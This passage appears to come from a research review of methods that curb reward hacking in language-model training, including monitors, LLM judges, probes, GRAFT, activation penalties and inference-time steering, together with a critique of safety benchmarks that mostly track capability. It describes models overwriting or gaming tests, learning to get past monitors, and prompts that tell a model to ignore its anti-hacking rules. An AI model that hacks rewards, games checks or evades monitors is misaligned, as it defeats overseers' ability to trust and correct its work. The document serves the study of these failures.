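In an earlier test on a fixed set of labelled answers, the judge was right 86% of the time, caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers. Yet simulated monitors with only 70% accuracy and random errors suppressed hacking at least as well as the judge and left the models at least as capable. Models can learn during training to get past a monitor, so its accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it will work.

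The comparison of judges supports this. On the labelled answers, GLM 5.1 was no more accurate than Qwen3 235B, at 85%, and caught the same 67% of hacks. Yet GLM 5.1, the stronger judge, did better on both measures when used during training in this environment. The team tested only four judges and wants to see more before relying on this pattern. Letting the judge reason before answering made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

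Changing how the monitor acted on the reward helped less. Small penalties didn't reduce hacking at all, and neither did monitors that flagged few attempts. Screening was no better than a penalty when the judge flagged attempts, and some runs still hacked when the probe flagged them. Giving partial credit for each test passed barely changed how far hacking spread.

On average, training on easier problems gave better results than ordinary training on both measures. But the method failed in six runs out of ten, a rate few developers would accept.

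*From Rebound to Remedy* adds evidence about why easier problems help. Its two main models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, tried to rewrite the tests from the first training steps, mostly failed, went back to solving problems honestly, and then returned to hacking. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. The researchers then kept the easier problems but limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Lower limits made both models return to hacking sooner. Since the problems stayed the same, this suggests that easier problems help by letting the model earn more reward honestly.

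### The medical and biography environments

Wong and colleagues used these findings to improve the monitors in their other two environments. They lowered the threshold for flagging an attempt and replaced hard training examples with easier ones. They also either used a stronger judge or, with the probe, screened attempts instead of penalising them. The table compares the results with unmonitored training.

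| Environment and monitor | Hacking with the simple version | Hacking with the improved version | Capability with the improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | 22.4 points lower | 1.2 points lower |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points lower | No loss |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | 9 points lower | Correctness and quality about the same |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | 86.2 points lower | Correctness and quality much higher |

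In the medical environment, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of the clean baseline. That level is above zero because the model sometimes agreed with mistaken patients even before training.

The probe reduced task performance surprisingly little. On labelled answers, lowering its threshold raised the share of hacks it caught from 18% to 75%, but also raised the share of other answers it wrongly flagged from 10% to 48%. Screening at the lower threshold therefore discards many honest answers. The easier questions probably made up for this. The untrained model answered about 56% of them correctly, compared with 25% of the standard ones. A group of 16 attempts would contain about nine correct answers instead of four, which leaves plenty to learn from even if the probe discards half.

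The easier questions also complicate the comparison, because they may have raised capability while the monitor lowered it. A baseline trained on the same questions would isolate the monitor's effect on capability. The team removed the improvements one at a time and found that each contributed to the result.

The improved judge therefore dominates unmonitored training in the medical environment. The improved probe makes a small trade-off, if any. If runs vary by about 2 points, two sets of ten runs can easily differ by 1.2 points by chance.

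The biography environment needs more care, because its official capability score rewards the hack. Adding only correctness and quality gives a fairer measure:

| Model | Correctness plus quality |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 |
| Clean baseline | 1.03 |
| Unmitigated baseline | 0.50 |
| Simple judge | 0.42 |
| Improved judge | 0.87 |
| Improved probe | 0.48 |

The improved judge stopped the hacking and clearly beat unmonitored training on this measure. But training with the judge gained only 0.17 over the starting model, compared with 0.33 for clean training, so the model kept about half of what it could have learned. That would fail a requirement to keep 80%. The improved probe caught only about 30% of hacks as they emerged in training, and the models trained with it ended up close to the unmitigated ones.

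Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance. The medical judge looks like an exception, since it matched the clean baseline's hack rate with no measured loss of performance. They may mean that no method did this in every environment, or may be counting the hacking that remained. They also warn that better monitoring can't replace careful design of the environment.

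### Why the 2025 results looked better

The same team's earlier benchmark, *Steering RL Training*, reported more encouraging results, especially for probe-based penalties, which prevented hacking in all three runs. The follow-up workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, covered the coding and medical environments. According to its abstract, the best methods matched clean training without a significant rise in hacking, though "variability across training runs" was a challenge.

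The number of runs is only one of several differences between the two coding experiments:

| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per method | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Test problems | 113 | 238 |
| Training data for the main probe | Answers from models that had learned this exploit | Examples of deception in other settings |
| Main judge | Claude Haiku 4.5, which caught 85–95% of hacks during training but flagged much honest work | Qwen3 235B, which caught 67% of hacks before training and flagged little honest work |

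Luck could explain why none of the three runs with the probe hacked in 2025, but it isn't the most likely explanation. If half of all runs with that probe hacked, there would be a one in eight chance that none of the three did.

The change of probe probably matters more. In 2026 the team trained a probe on answers from three unmonitored runs. It was much like the earlier one, and it suppressed hacking with both the original and the new seeds. So the favourable result seems to hold for developers who already have examples of the exploit, but not for those who must rely on a general deception probe.

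The judges differ in a similar way. The 2025 judge flagged far more attempts and largely suppressed hacking, while most runs hacked under the first 2026 judge. Wong and colleagues now recommend setting monitors to catch more hacks and accepting more false alarms, which is closer to how the 2025 judge behaved.

Screening with the exact monitor used the true labels both times, so neither explanation applies to it. Its results were probably worse in 2026 because there were more runs and training was longer.

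### GRAFT

Ward and colleagues call their method GRAFT, short for gradient routing adapter fine-tuning. They add two equal sets of neurons, "retain" and "forget", to every layer of the model. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the two sets together add about 0.7% to its size. The original parameters stay fixed. Training then works as follows:

1. The model attempts the main task with both sets active, and a monitor flags some of the attempts.
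2. Unflagged attempts update both sets. Flagged attempts update only the forget set.
3. The model also practises a second task, one without a known loophole, with the forget set switched off. These attempts update only the retain set.
4. After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

The updates for the two sets are

$$g_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell + \sum_{\text{second task}} \nabla \ell\Big), \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla \ell + 2\sum_{\text{flagged}} \nabla \ell\Big),$$

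where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of an attempt's loss with respect to the set in question and $N$ is the total number of attempts. The factor of 2 makes up for the missing update to the retain set. Without it, flagged attempts would have less influence than unflagged ones, and the monitor would in effect be changing the reward.

The main experiment used the Countdown-Code number puzzle. Fine-tuning on examples that included a few hacks gave the starting model a hack rate of 4.7%. The team built a monitor that catches every hack of one type and misses all the others.

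| Method | Runs | Hack rate | Puzzles solved with the loophole closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 4.7% | 60.2% |
| GRAFT | 8 | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| GRAFT without the second task | 3 | 0.4% | 77.8% |
| GRAFT without routing (every attempt updates both sets) | 3 | About 22% | About the same as GRAFT |
| Reward penalty | 3 | About 26% | At most about the same as GRAFT |
| Inoculation prompting | 3 | Lower than with no mitigation, but not eliminated | Lower than GRAFT |
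| Preventative steering | 3 | Lower than with no mitigation, but not eliminated | Lower than GRAFT |
| Second task only | 3 | No learned hacking | Slightly above the starting model |
| No mitigation | 3 | Most attempts | Far below the starting model |

GRAFT beats its starting model on both measures, so its low hack rate can't be the result of learning too little. The capability gain is roughly 16 points according to the paper's text and 19 points when calculated from its table. The standard error is 1 point, so the gain is clear either way. Before the team deleted the forget set, the same models hacked on up to 38% of attempts.

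The penalty stopped every hack that the monitor could detect, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was safe. With GRAFT, hacks the monitor couldn't detect never became common during training, probably because the model was free to learn the detectable hack, which already earned full reward, and had little to gain from finding others.

GRAFT was run eight times and each baseline three times, which doesn't bias the averages but makes the baseline averages less certain. The gap in hack rate between GRAFT and the penalty is large enough to hold up despite this uncertainty. If all three penalty runs hacked more than all eight GRAFT runs, a rank test would give p = 2/165, or about 0.01. The solve rates are much closer, and three runs per baseline are too few to distinguish GRAFT from the best baselines.

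Uneven tuning is a more serious problem for the comparison with inoculation prompting. The team tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT, the penalty and preventative steering, but ran inoculation prompting at the rate used for unmitigated training, where two of three runs collapsed. A better rate might have improved its results. GRAFT used a third of that rate, and a lower rate can reduce hacking by itself. That doesn't explain GRAFT's result, because the version without routing used the same rate as GRAFT and still hacked on about 22% of attempts.

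The experiment also has no clean baseline trained on the puzzle itself, so while GRAFT clearly preserved a lot of learning, it's impossible to tell what share.

In several other tests GRAFT lost its lead. When the team made hacking possible on only half of the puzzles, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures, and all the methods solved about the same number of puzzles. On two other coding tasks, training on the second task alone beat GRAFT on both measures:

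| Task | Measure | GRAFT | Second task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Problems solved | 68.9% | 75.1% |
| HumanEval | Hack rate | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| LeetCode | Hidden tests passed | 31.3% | 46.4% |
| LeetCode | Hack rate | 9.9% | 8.8% |

The LeetCode result is unsurprising because models in that group trained only on LeetCode, the second task. The HumanEval result is better evidence that GRAFT loses some general coding ability.

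Ward and colleagues also trained a very small model (135 million parameters) in six toy environments. GRAFT hacked least, but it often performed worse on the task than the reward penalty did. The researchers suggest two reasons. First, unflagged attempts update both sets, so deleting the forget set can also delete useful skills. Second, GRAFT doesn't change the reward, so a model may end up producing only hacks, which leaves no honest attempts to reinforce. GRAFT can also fail to remove hacking. When the researchers swapped which hacks the monitor could and couldn't detect in an arithmetic environment, the final model hacked about 60% of the time.

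The largest GRAFT experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions and tested it on 99 tasks. When the prompt told the model to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks and solved about as many honestly. Without that prompt, nearly every method cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT solved more tasks without routing than with it. Each method was run only once, which is too little to rank them.

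Ward and colleagues write that GRAFT is on the Pareto frontier but "does not dominate", which seems right. GRAFT dominates the starting model on the puzzle, but in the toy environments neither GRAFT nor penalties dominates the other, and GRAFT has not been shown to beat well-tuned inoculation prompting.

### Penalties based on a model's activations

Representation engineering looks for directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts, then measures or changes the activations along them. *From Rebound to Remedy* uses it to build a penalty that needs no examples of hacking. The researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about coding, in which one sentence describes an illegitimate shortcut and the other doesn't. They took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence over 60 pairs as the "shortcut" direction, and used the other 20 pairs to check it.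 Each attempt gets a score for how far its activations point in this direction, and $z$ is that score relative to the other attempts at the same problem, in standard deviations.

The more successful of two versions changes the reward $r$ of every attempt with an above-average score to

$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Attempts with below-average scores keep their full reward.

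At the paper's setting of $\alpha = 2$, this penalty makes the reward negative for any positive $z$, because $\sigma(z)$ then lies between 0.5 and 1. A successful hack with $z = 1$ earns 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73), or about −1.6. At $\alpha = 1$, the same hack would earn about 0.9, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. This probably explains why the hack rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when the researchers raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 2, and then levelled off.

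Some attempts in almost every group score above average even when nobody hacks, so the formula should also punish many honest solutions. Yet in an environment without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it. (The method section takes the score from the end of the prompt, which is identical for all attempts at a problem and would make every $z$ zero. The experiments presumably used activations from the response.)

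The main results come from the same kind of LeetCode environment, where models can overwrite the tests:

| Model | Training | Hack rate | LeetCode solved | HumanEval solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Clean baseline | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No mitigation | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 61.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Penalty from activations | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% |
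| Llama-3.2-3B | Clean baseline | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No mitigation | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Penalty from a judge | 23.6% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Penalty from activations | 15.1% | 5.1% | 47.6% |

Without a mitigation, Phi-4-mini hacked on almost every attempt and solved only 1.2% of LeetCode problems once the loophole was closed. It could still program, since it solved 57.3% of HumanEval problems, but it had mostly stopped attempting real solutions to problems that resembled those in training. With the mitigation, it solved 12.0% of the LeetCode problems. Part of that gain comes from attempting real solutions again, so HumanEval is a better measure of how much programming skill the mitigation preserved.

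Among the mitigations tested, the activation penalty had the lowest hack rate and the highest solve rate on both models, but the table has no error ranges or run counts. The researchers repeated training with five seeds to confirm the pattern of failed hacking, retreat and return, but this doesn't show how much the final scores vary. The two penalties differ by 7 to 9 points in hacking and 1 to 4 points in LeetCode accuracy, and another set of runs might shrink or reverse these gaps. The researchers chose $\alpha$ from Phi-4-mini's results, so Llama provides the fairer test.

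The advantage over no mitigation is much better supported, and it also appeared in two Qwen3 models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, hacking fell from 79.0% to 18.1% and the solve rate rose from 11.5% to 20.1%. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by similar amounts.

Models trained with the penalty still did worse than cleanly trained ones on both measures. LeetCode accuracy was about a fifth lower for Phi-4-mini and a quarter lower for Llama, and both hacked far more often. The tables leave out the untrained models, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining accuracy came from training.

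### Steering a finished model

A developer can also use such a direction after training, while the model works. This can't impair learning, but it might make the model less competent or less coherent. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-27B working as a coding agent for up to 120 turns per task.

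They compared two main ways of steering. Addition shifts the model's activations by a fixed amount at every step of its reasoning. Capping intervenes only when the activation $h$ points too far along a hacking direction $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; v^\top h - \tau)\,v.$$

If the component along $v$ is below the limit $\tau$, nothing changes. If it is above, the formula trims it back to $\tau$.

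The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, which alters the tests of ordinary programming problems so that a model can pass only by cheating. The team measured hacking on 30 altered problems and capability on the original versions, with two attempts at each. The table shows selected results, with 90% confidence intervals for the two main measures.

| Setting | Hack rate | Honest submissions | Original problems solved |
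|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% (18–37) | 60% | 75% (65–83) |
| Written rules against hacking in the prompt | 2% (0–7) | 78% | 77% (67–84) |
| Capping along the average difference between hacking and declining to hack | 3% (1–10) | 72% | 77% (67–84) |
| Adding an optimised vector | 0% (0–4) | 92% | 82% (72–88) |
| Capping along an optimised vector | 2% (0–7) | 75% | 63% (53–73) |

Honest submissions are a useful measure alongside hack rate, because a model that never submits anything has a hack rate of zero. Without steering, the model hacked on 27% of attempts, submitted honestly on 60%, and did neither on the rest. The best steering vector raised honest submissions to 92%, so it didn't reduce hacking by making the model give up.

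Hacking clearly fell, from 16 of 60 attempts to none. The apparent gain in capability is much less certain, because the rise in solve rate from 75% to 82% is only four more solved attempts, and the team tried 20 steering settings on the same test problems. A slightly weaker version of the same vector gave 77% and a slightly stronger one 72%. Across the 15 settings that cut hacking to 3% or less, the solve rate averaged 72%. Steering probably lowers the solve rate only a little on average, but some settings may lower it by more than 10 points.

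The written rules did almost as well as the best vector and are much simpler to use. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile, and most of the rules' benefit disappeared when the user's message told the model to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. They didn't test steered models with that message, so the experiment doesn't show that steering is more robust.

They also tried steering on 309 requests outside agentic coding, using a new vector optimised for that setting. Without steering, the model hacked 42% of the time and gave complete, honest answers 54% of the time. At one strength, steering reduced hacking to 12%, with 82% of answers complete and honest and 6% degenerate. A slightly greater strength halved hacking to 6%, but degenerate answers rose to 11% and complete, honest answers only to 83%. Both strengths were far better than no steering, but the increase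 in strength mostly replaced hacks with useless answers.

### The results side by side

The figures below come from different models, tasks and definitions of hacking, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They also exclude two of the best results on both measures, which came from removing examples of hacking from the fine-tuning data (*Countdown-Code*) and opportunities to hack from the environment (Thaman's hardened environment), rather than from discouraging hacking.

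| Mitigation | Runs per method | Hacking | Capability with the loophole closed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues: simple probe penalty, coding | 10 | Most runs still hack | Slightly below the untrained model | The untrained model dominates it |
| Wong and colleagues: GLM 5.1 as judge instead of Qwen3 235B, coding | 10 | Lower | 19.4% instead of 12.7% | Dominance over the weaker judge |
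| Wong and colleagues: easier training problems, coding | 10 | 60% of runs instead of 100% | About 4 points higher | Dominance over ordinary training, but most runs still hack |
| Wong and colleagues: improved probe, medical | 10 | 22.4 points lower | 1.2 points lower | Small trade-off, possibly chance |
| Wong and colleagues: improved judge, medical | 10 | 23.2 points lower | No loss | Dominance over unmonitored training |
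| Wong and colleagues: improved judge, biography | 10 | 86.2 points lower | Correctness plus quality 0.87, against 0.50 unmitigated and 1.03 clean | Dominance over unmonitored training, trade-off against clean training |
| Ward and colleagues: GRAFT, number puzzle | 8, against 3 for baselines | 1.6%, against 4.7% before training | 79.2%, against 60.2% before training | Dominance over the starting model, undecided against inoculation prompting |
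| Ward and colleagues: GRAFT, toy environments | 3 | Lowest of the methods tested | Often below the reward penalty | Trade-off |
| *From Rebound to Remedy*: activation penalty, Phi-4-mini | Not stated | 24.9%, against 99.9% unmitigated | 12.0%, against 1.2% unmitigated and 15.2% clean | Dominance over no mitigation, undecided against a judge penalty |
| Meek and colleagues: best steering vector | No training, 60 attempts | 0%, against 27% unsteered | 82%, against 75% unsteered | Less hacking, effect on capability undecided |

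## Safetywashing and the correlation of safety scores with capability

A mitigation can look successful because the model became less capable. A developer comparing two released models can make the reverse mistake of presenting a general gain in capability as progress in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this practice *safetywashing*.

If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can raise it by training a larger model on more data, then report the increase as a safety improvement without having done any safety research. Ren and colleagues attribute this practice to public relations, grant applications that present capability work as safety work, and a habit of treating anything from a well-known safety team as safety research.

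One of Ren and colleagues' examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and a second set adds enough information to answer them. The second set is a control for reading comprehension, and scores on it correlate strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting those scores as a safety result.

### Calculating the correlation

Ren and colleagues measured how closely each safety benchmark follows capability in four steps:

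1. They collected the scores of $m$ models on $b$ capability benchmarks in a matrix $B$, with one row per model. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and common sense.
2. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They found the first principal component, $PC_1$, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Model $i$'s capability score is $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$.
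4. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety score, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. It captured 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not been fine-tuned for chat. A single number therefore describes general capability fairly well.

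Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models. Two rankings of five models that differ only by having two separate pairs of neighbouring models swapped have a correlation of 0.8, or 80% in the notation of Ren and colleagues. They cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics scores of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and ACT. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. They treat anything below 40% as low.

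| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | A language model rates its conversation highly | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get around its refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
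| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Around half of the benchmarks they examined had high correlations with capability. Training compute gave similar results, with a correlation of 83.1% for TruthfulQA.

A negative correlation means that more capable models scored as less safe. Ren and colleagues describe the MACHIAVELLI correlation as low, although its size is above their 40% threshold. The sign matters more than the size for their argument, because developers can't expect to raise a negatively correlated score just by making models more capable. But a method might raise such a score by making a model less capable.

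They suggest that tests of moral knowledge may follow capability more closely than tests of behaviour, but warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. A hack rate measures behaviour, so its correlation with capability would also need to be tested.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the highest-scoring models that Ren and colleagues list, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are from 2024. Research on language models generally dates quickly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median paper in its sample tested models 10.45 points behind the best available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of capability. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

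The correlations can also change as models become more capable. In an August 2024 companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, Ren and three co-authors noted that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models. They expected the correlation for sycophancy to change in the same way.

### A measure that works within one model but not across models

A model is well calibrated if it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its chosen answer and $p(c)$ the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The score for the chosen answers then splits into two parts:

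$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(c)(1-p(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The first part measures calibration, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second part depends on accuracy and approaches zero when the model is nearly always right. The invented example below has two models, each of which uses a single confidence level for all its answers.

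| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, overconfident | 60% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| A, after correction | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Correcting A's confidence leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the improvement in its Brier score from 0.28 to 0.24 comes entirely from better calibration. But B scores far better than the corrected A, even though B is overconfident and the corrected A is perfectly calibrated. The difference between A's and B's Brier scores therefore mostly reflects B's higher accuracy.

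Real models follow the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the correlation between accuracy and calibration across chat models was 95.5% when Ren and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, but 20.1% when they used the RMS calibration error.

One response is to use the Brier score only to compare methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues think such rules are too weak, because later researchers ignore them once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer measures that exclude capability by design, such as RMS calibration error.

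Starting from the same model isn't enough to match capability in reward hacking evaluations either, because a mitigation applied during training can change how much the model learns. Reporting only how often a model hacks on problems it can't solve would remove the most direct effect of capability, much as RMS calibration error does, but a model too weak to carry out the exploit would still score well.

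### What this means for mitigations

A model's hack rate can fall because the model becomes either more capable or less capable. In the earlier example, the rate fell from 40% to 20% only because the model learned to solve more problems. A developer who advertised this as a safety improvement would be safetywashing, because the model still hacks on half of the problems it can't solve. A mitigation that impairs learning could produce the same fall by leaving the model too weak to find the exploit.

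In both cases, reporting capability next to the hack rate would reveal the problem. The correlation across models can't replace this, because it doesn't show what an intervention, such as chat fine-tuning, does to one model. Ren and colleagues found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Its correlation with accuracy was low in both groups, so the correlation alone would not have shown this difference.

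An intervention can also have different effects on different models. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested SafeLoRA in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. SafeLoRA is meant to keep a model safe during fine-tuning for a task. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of added parameters. SafeLoRA then adjusts any parts of the resulting changes to the model that differ too much from the direction in which its original safety and instruction training moved its weights.

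The researchers measured task accuracy and the share of answers to 1,840 harmful prompts that an automated judge, Llama Guard 3, flagged as unsafe. The table compares the most accurate LoRA version with selected SafeLoRA versions.

| Model and task | SafeLoRA version | Accuracy, LoRA → SafeLoRA | Unsafe answers, LoRA → SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | Safest | 68.5% → 49.7% | 6.9% → 2.5% |
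| Llama-8B, school mathematics | Most accurate | 68.5% → 67.8% | 6.9% → 3.2% |
| Qwen-4B, school mathematics | Most accurate | 72.8% → 79.1% | 8.5% → 6.9% |
| Qwen-8B, science | Most accurate | 77.7% → 75.9% | 5.7% → 9.7% |

SafeLoRA beat ordinary fine-tuning on both measures in one case and lost on both in another. The first two rows show why the choice of version matters. Llama-8B solved 45.9% of the mathematics problems before fine-tuning, so the safest version kept only about 17% of the gain from training. The most accurate version kept about 97% of the gain and still achieved about 85% of the reduction in unsafe answers. A paper that reported only safety would have chosen the safest version. (The researchers picked each version from several settings and training lengths, so luck may account for some of the smaller differences.)

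A model that has lost capability can also appear less safe. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend that safety evaluations also check whether answers are coherent. For Qwen-4B, ordinary fine-tuning on these questions gave an unsafe rate of 48.7%, compared with 5.7% for the most accurate SafeLoRA version. Some of that difference is probably because the SafeLoRA version gave more coherent answers.

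### The 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether developers could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They tested four:

- R-Judge shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether the behaviour was unsafe.
- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads.
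- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

The panel had up to 22 models, released in 2024 or 2025 by nine organisations. Eighteen models had usable results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but only five had results on AgentDojo. The researchers measured capability by combining scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For some outcomes, they later expanded the panel to 41 models from 12 organisations.

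To adjust for capability, they ranked the models on each measure and used regression to remove the part of each ranking that capability predicted. They then correlated what was left. The table gives the main results. Higher safety scores in it always mean safer behaviour.

| Relationship | Original panel | Expanded panel |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and success on customer-service tasks | +0.60 | Not repeated |
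| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |
| AgentHarm and resisting jailbreaks, adjusted for capability | +0.72 | Not repeated |

More capable models did better on ordinary tasks, but capability had no consistent relationship with safety. The two safety correlations changed when the panel grew, but chance could explain both changes.

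The correlation of +0.72 is the strongest evidence that a safety benchmark can measure something beyond general knowledge. But AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, which makes the correlation less impressive. Resampling whole organisations gave a wide 95% interval, from +0.17 to +0.97.

Correlations within organisations varied even more. For avoiding blackmail and leaks, the correlation with capability was +0.71 among Anthropic's models, +0.59 among OpenAI's, −0.90 among Qwen's and −1.00 among Mistral's. The average correlation over six organisations was −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, and +0.26 for jailbreaks. Each organisation had only four to eight models, so the individual figures mean little. Four models in random order would give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve. The results don't support a general rule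 that a developer's more capable models are safer, or less safe.

The early results also show that a small panel can be misleading. With seven models, good scores on R-Judge seemed to go with bad scores on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was +0.02 when the panel grew to 18. About a quarter of random groups of seven from the larger panel gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

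### Scores that reward refusal or failure

Several of these benchmarks give good scores to models that do something trivial. On R-Judge, the main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

With $\pi = 0.527$, this is 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. All five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

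Refusal caused a different problem in the jailbreak test. The researchers first used a single jailbreak template, and 11 of the 22 models refused every request. These models all had perfect scores, so the test couldn't rank them. Averaging scores over three templates removed this ceiling, and the adjusted correlation with AgentHarm rose from +0.50 to +0.72.

A perfect score on harmful requests also doesn't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses almost everything. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of them and o3-mini refused 30%, while no other model refused more than 15%. Across models, refusal rates on harmless requests had almost no correlation with AgentHarm scores, so excessive refusal probably doesn't explain the benchmark's overall results.

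AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a mitigation could raise a model's score by impairing its ability to use tools. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused the harmful tasks, or tried them and failed. Scoring refusals and failed attempts separately would help to show which happened.

### Designing better safety benchmarks

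Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards harmful actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and LMArena ratings, which are based on users' votes between pairs of answers. That correlation depends on the choice of capability measure. Ren and colleagues treated an earlier version of the same ratings as an alignment benchmark and found a 62.1% correlation with their own capability score.

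Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed the design of 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (January 2026). They found that 81% covered only known risks, 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, and 89% used fixed test data. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

Their ten recommendations include stating which risks a benchmark leaves out, reporting uncertainty, justifying severity ratings and recording the exact model version. They also recommend weighting failures by how often the situation arises in real use:

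$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}.$$

For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of requests for hateful content and 80.6% of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.14% of requests were for hateful content and 5.9% were for sexual content. The model would therefore comply with about 7 hateful requests and 1,150 sexual ones per 100,000 queries, a much larger difference than the refusal rates alone suggest.

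Yu and colleagues mention the concern that safety scores may reflect capability, but none of their ten recommendations is specifically about it. A benchmark could follow all ten and still mostly give higher scores to more capable models, so researchers need to check separately how closely its scores track capability.

### Objections to the safetywashing critique

A property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. A medical chatbot that repeats misconceptions is dangerous, and a more capable model that makes fewer such mistakes is safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that safety researchers should prioritize problems that ordinary progress won't solve.

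That is a reasonable way to allocate research effort, but it relies on improvement coming soon enough and going far enough, which a rank correlation can't show. The correlation with capability could be 100% even if every model in a panel gave dangerous advice on at least a third of questions. As *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* acknowledges, the benchmark might also miss cases in which safety doesn't improve with capability.

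A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues agree. Random scores would have a correlation near zero. A more realistic example is R-Judge, where the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe had a correlation of only +0.16 with MMLU, compared with +0.76 for F1. But a model could get a perfect score on the first measure by labelling every record safe. Researchers also need evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, such as agreement with a different test of the same behaviour.

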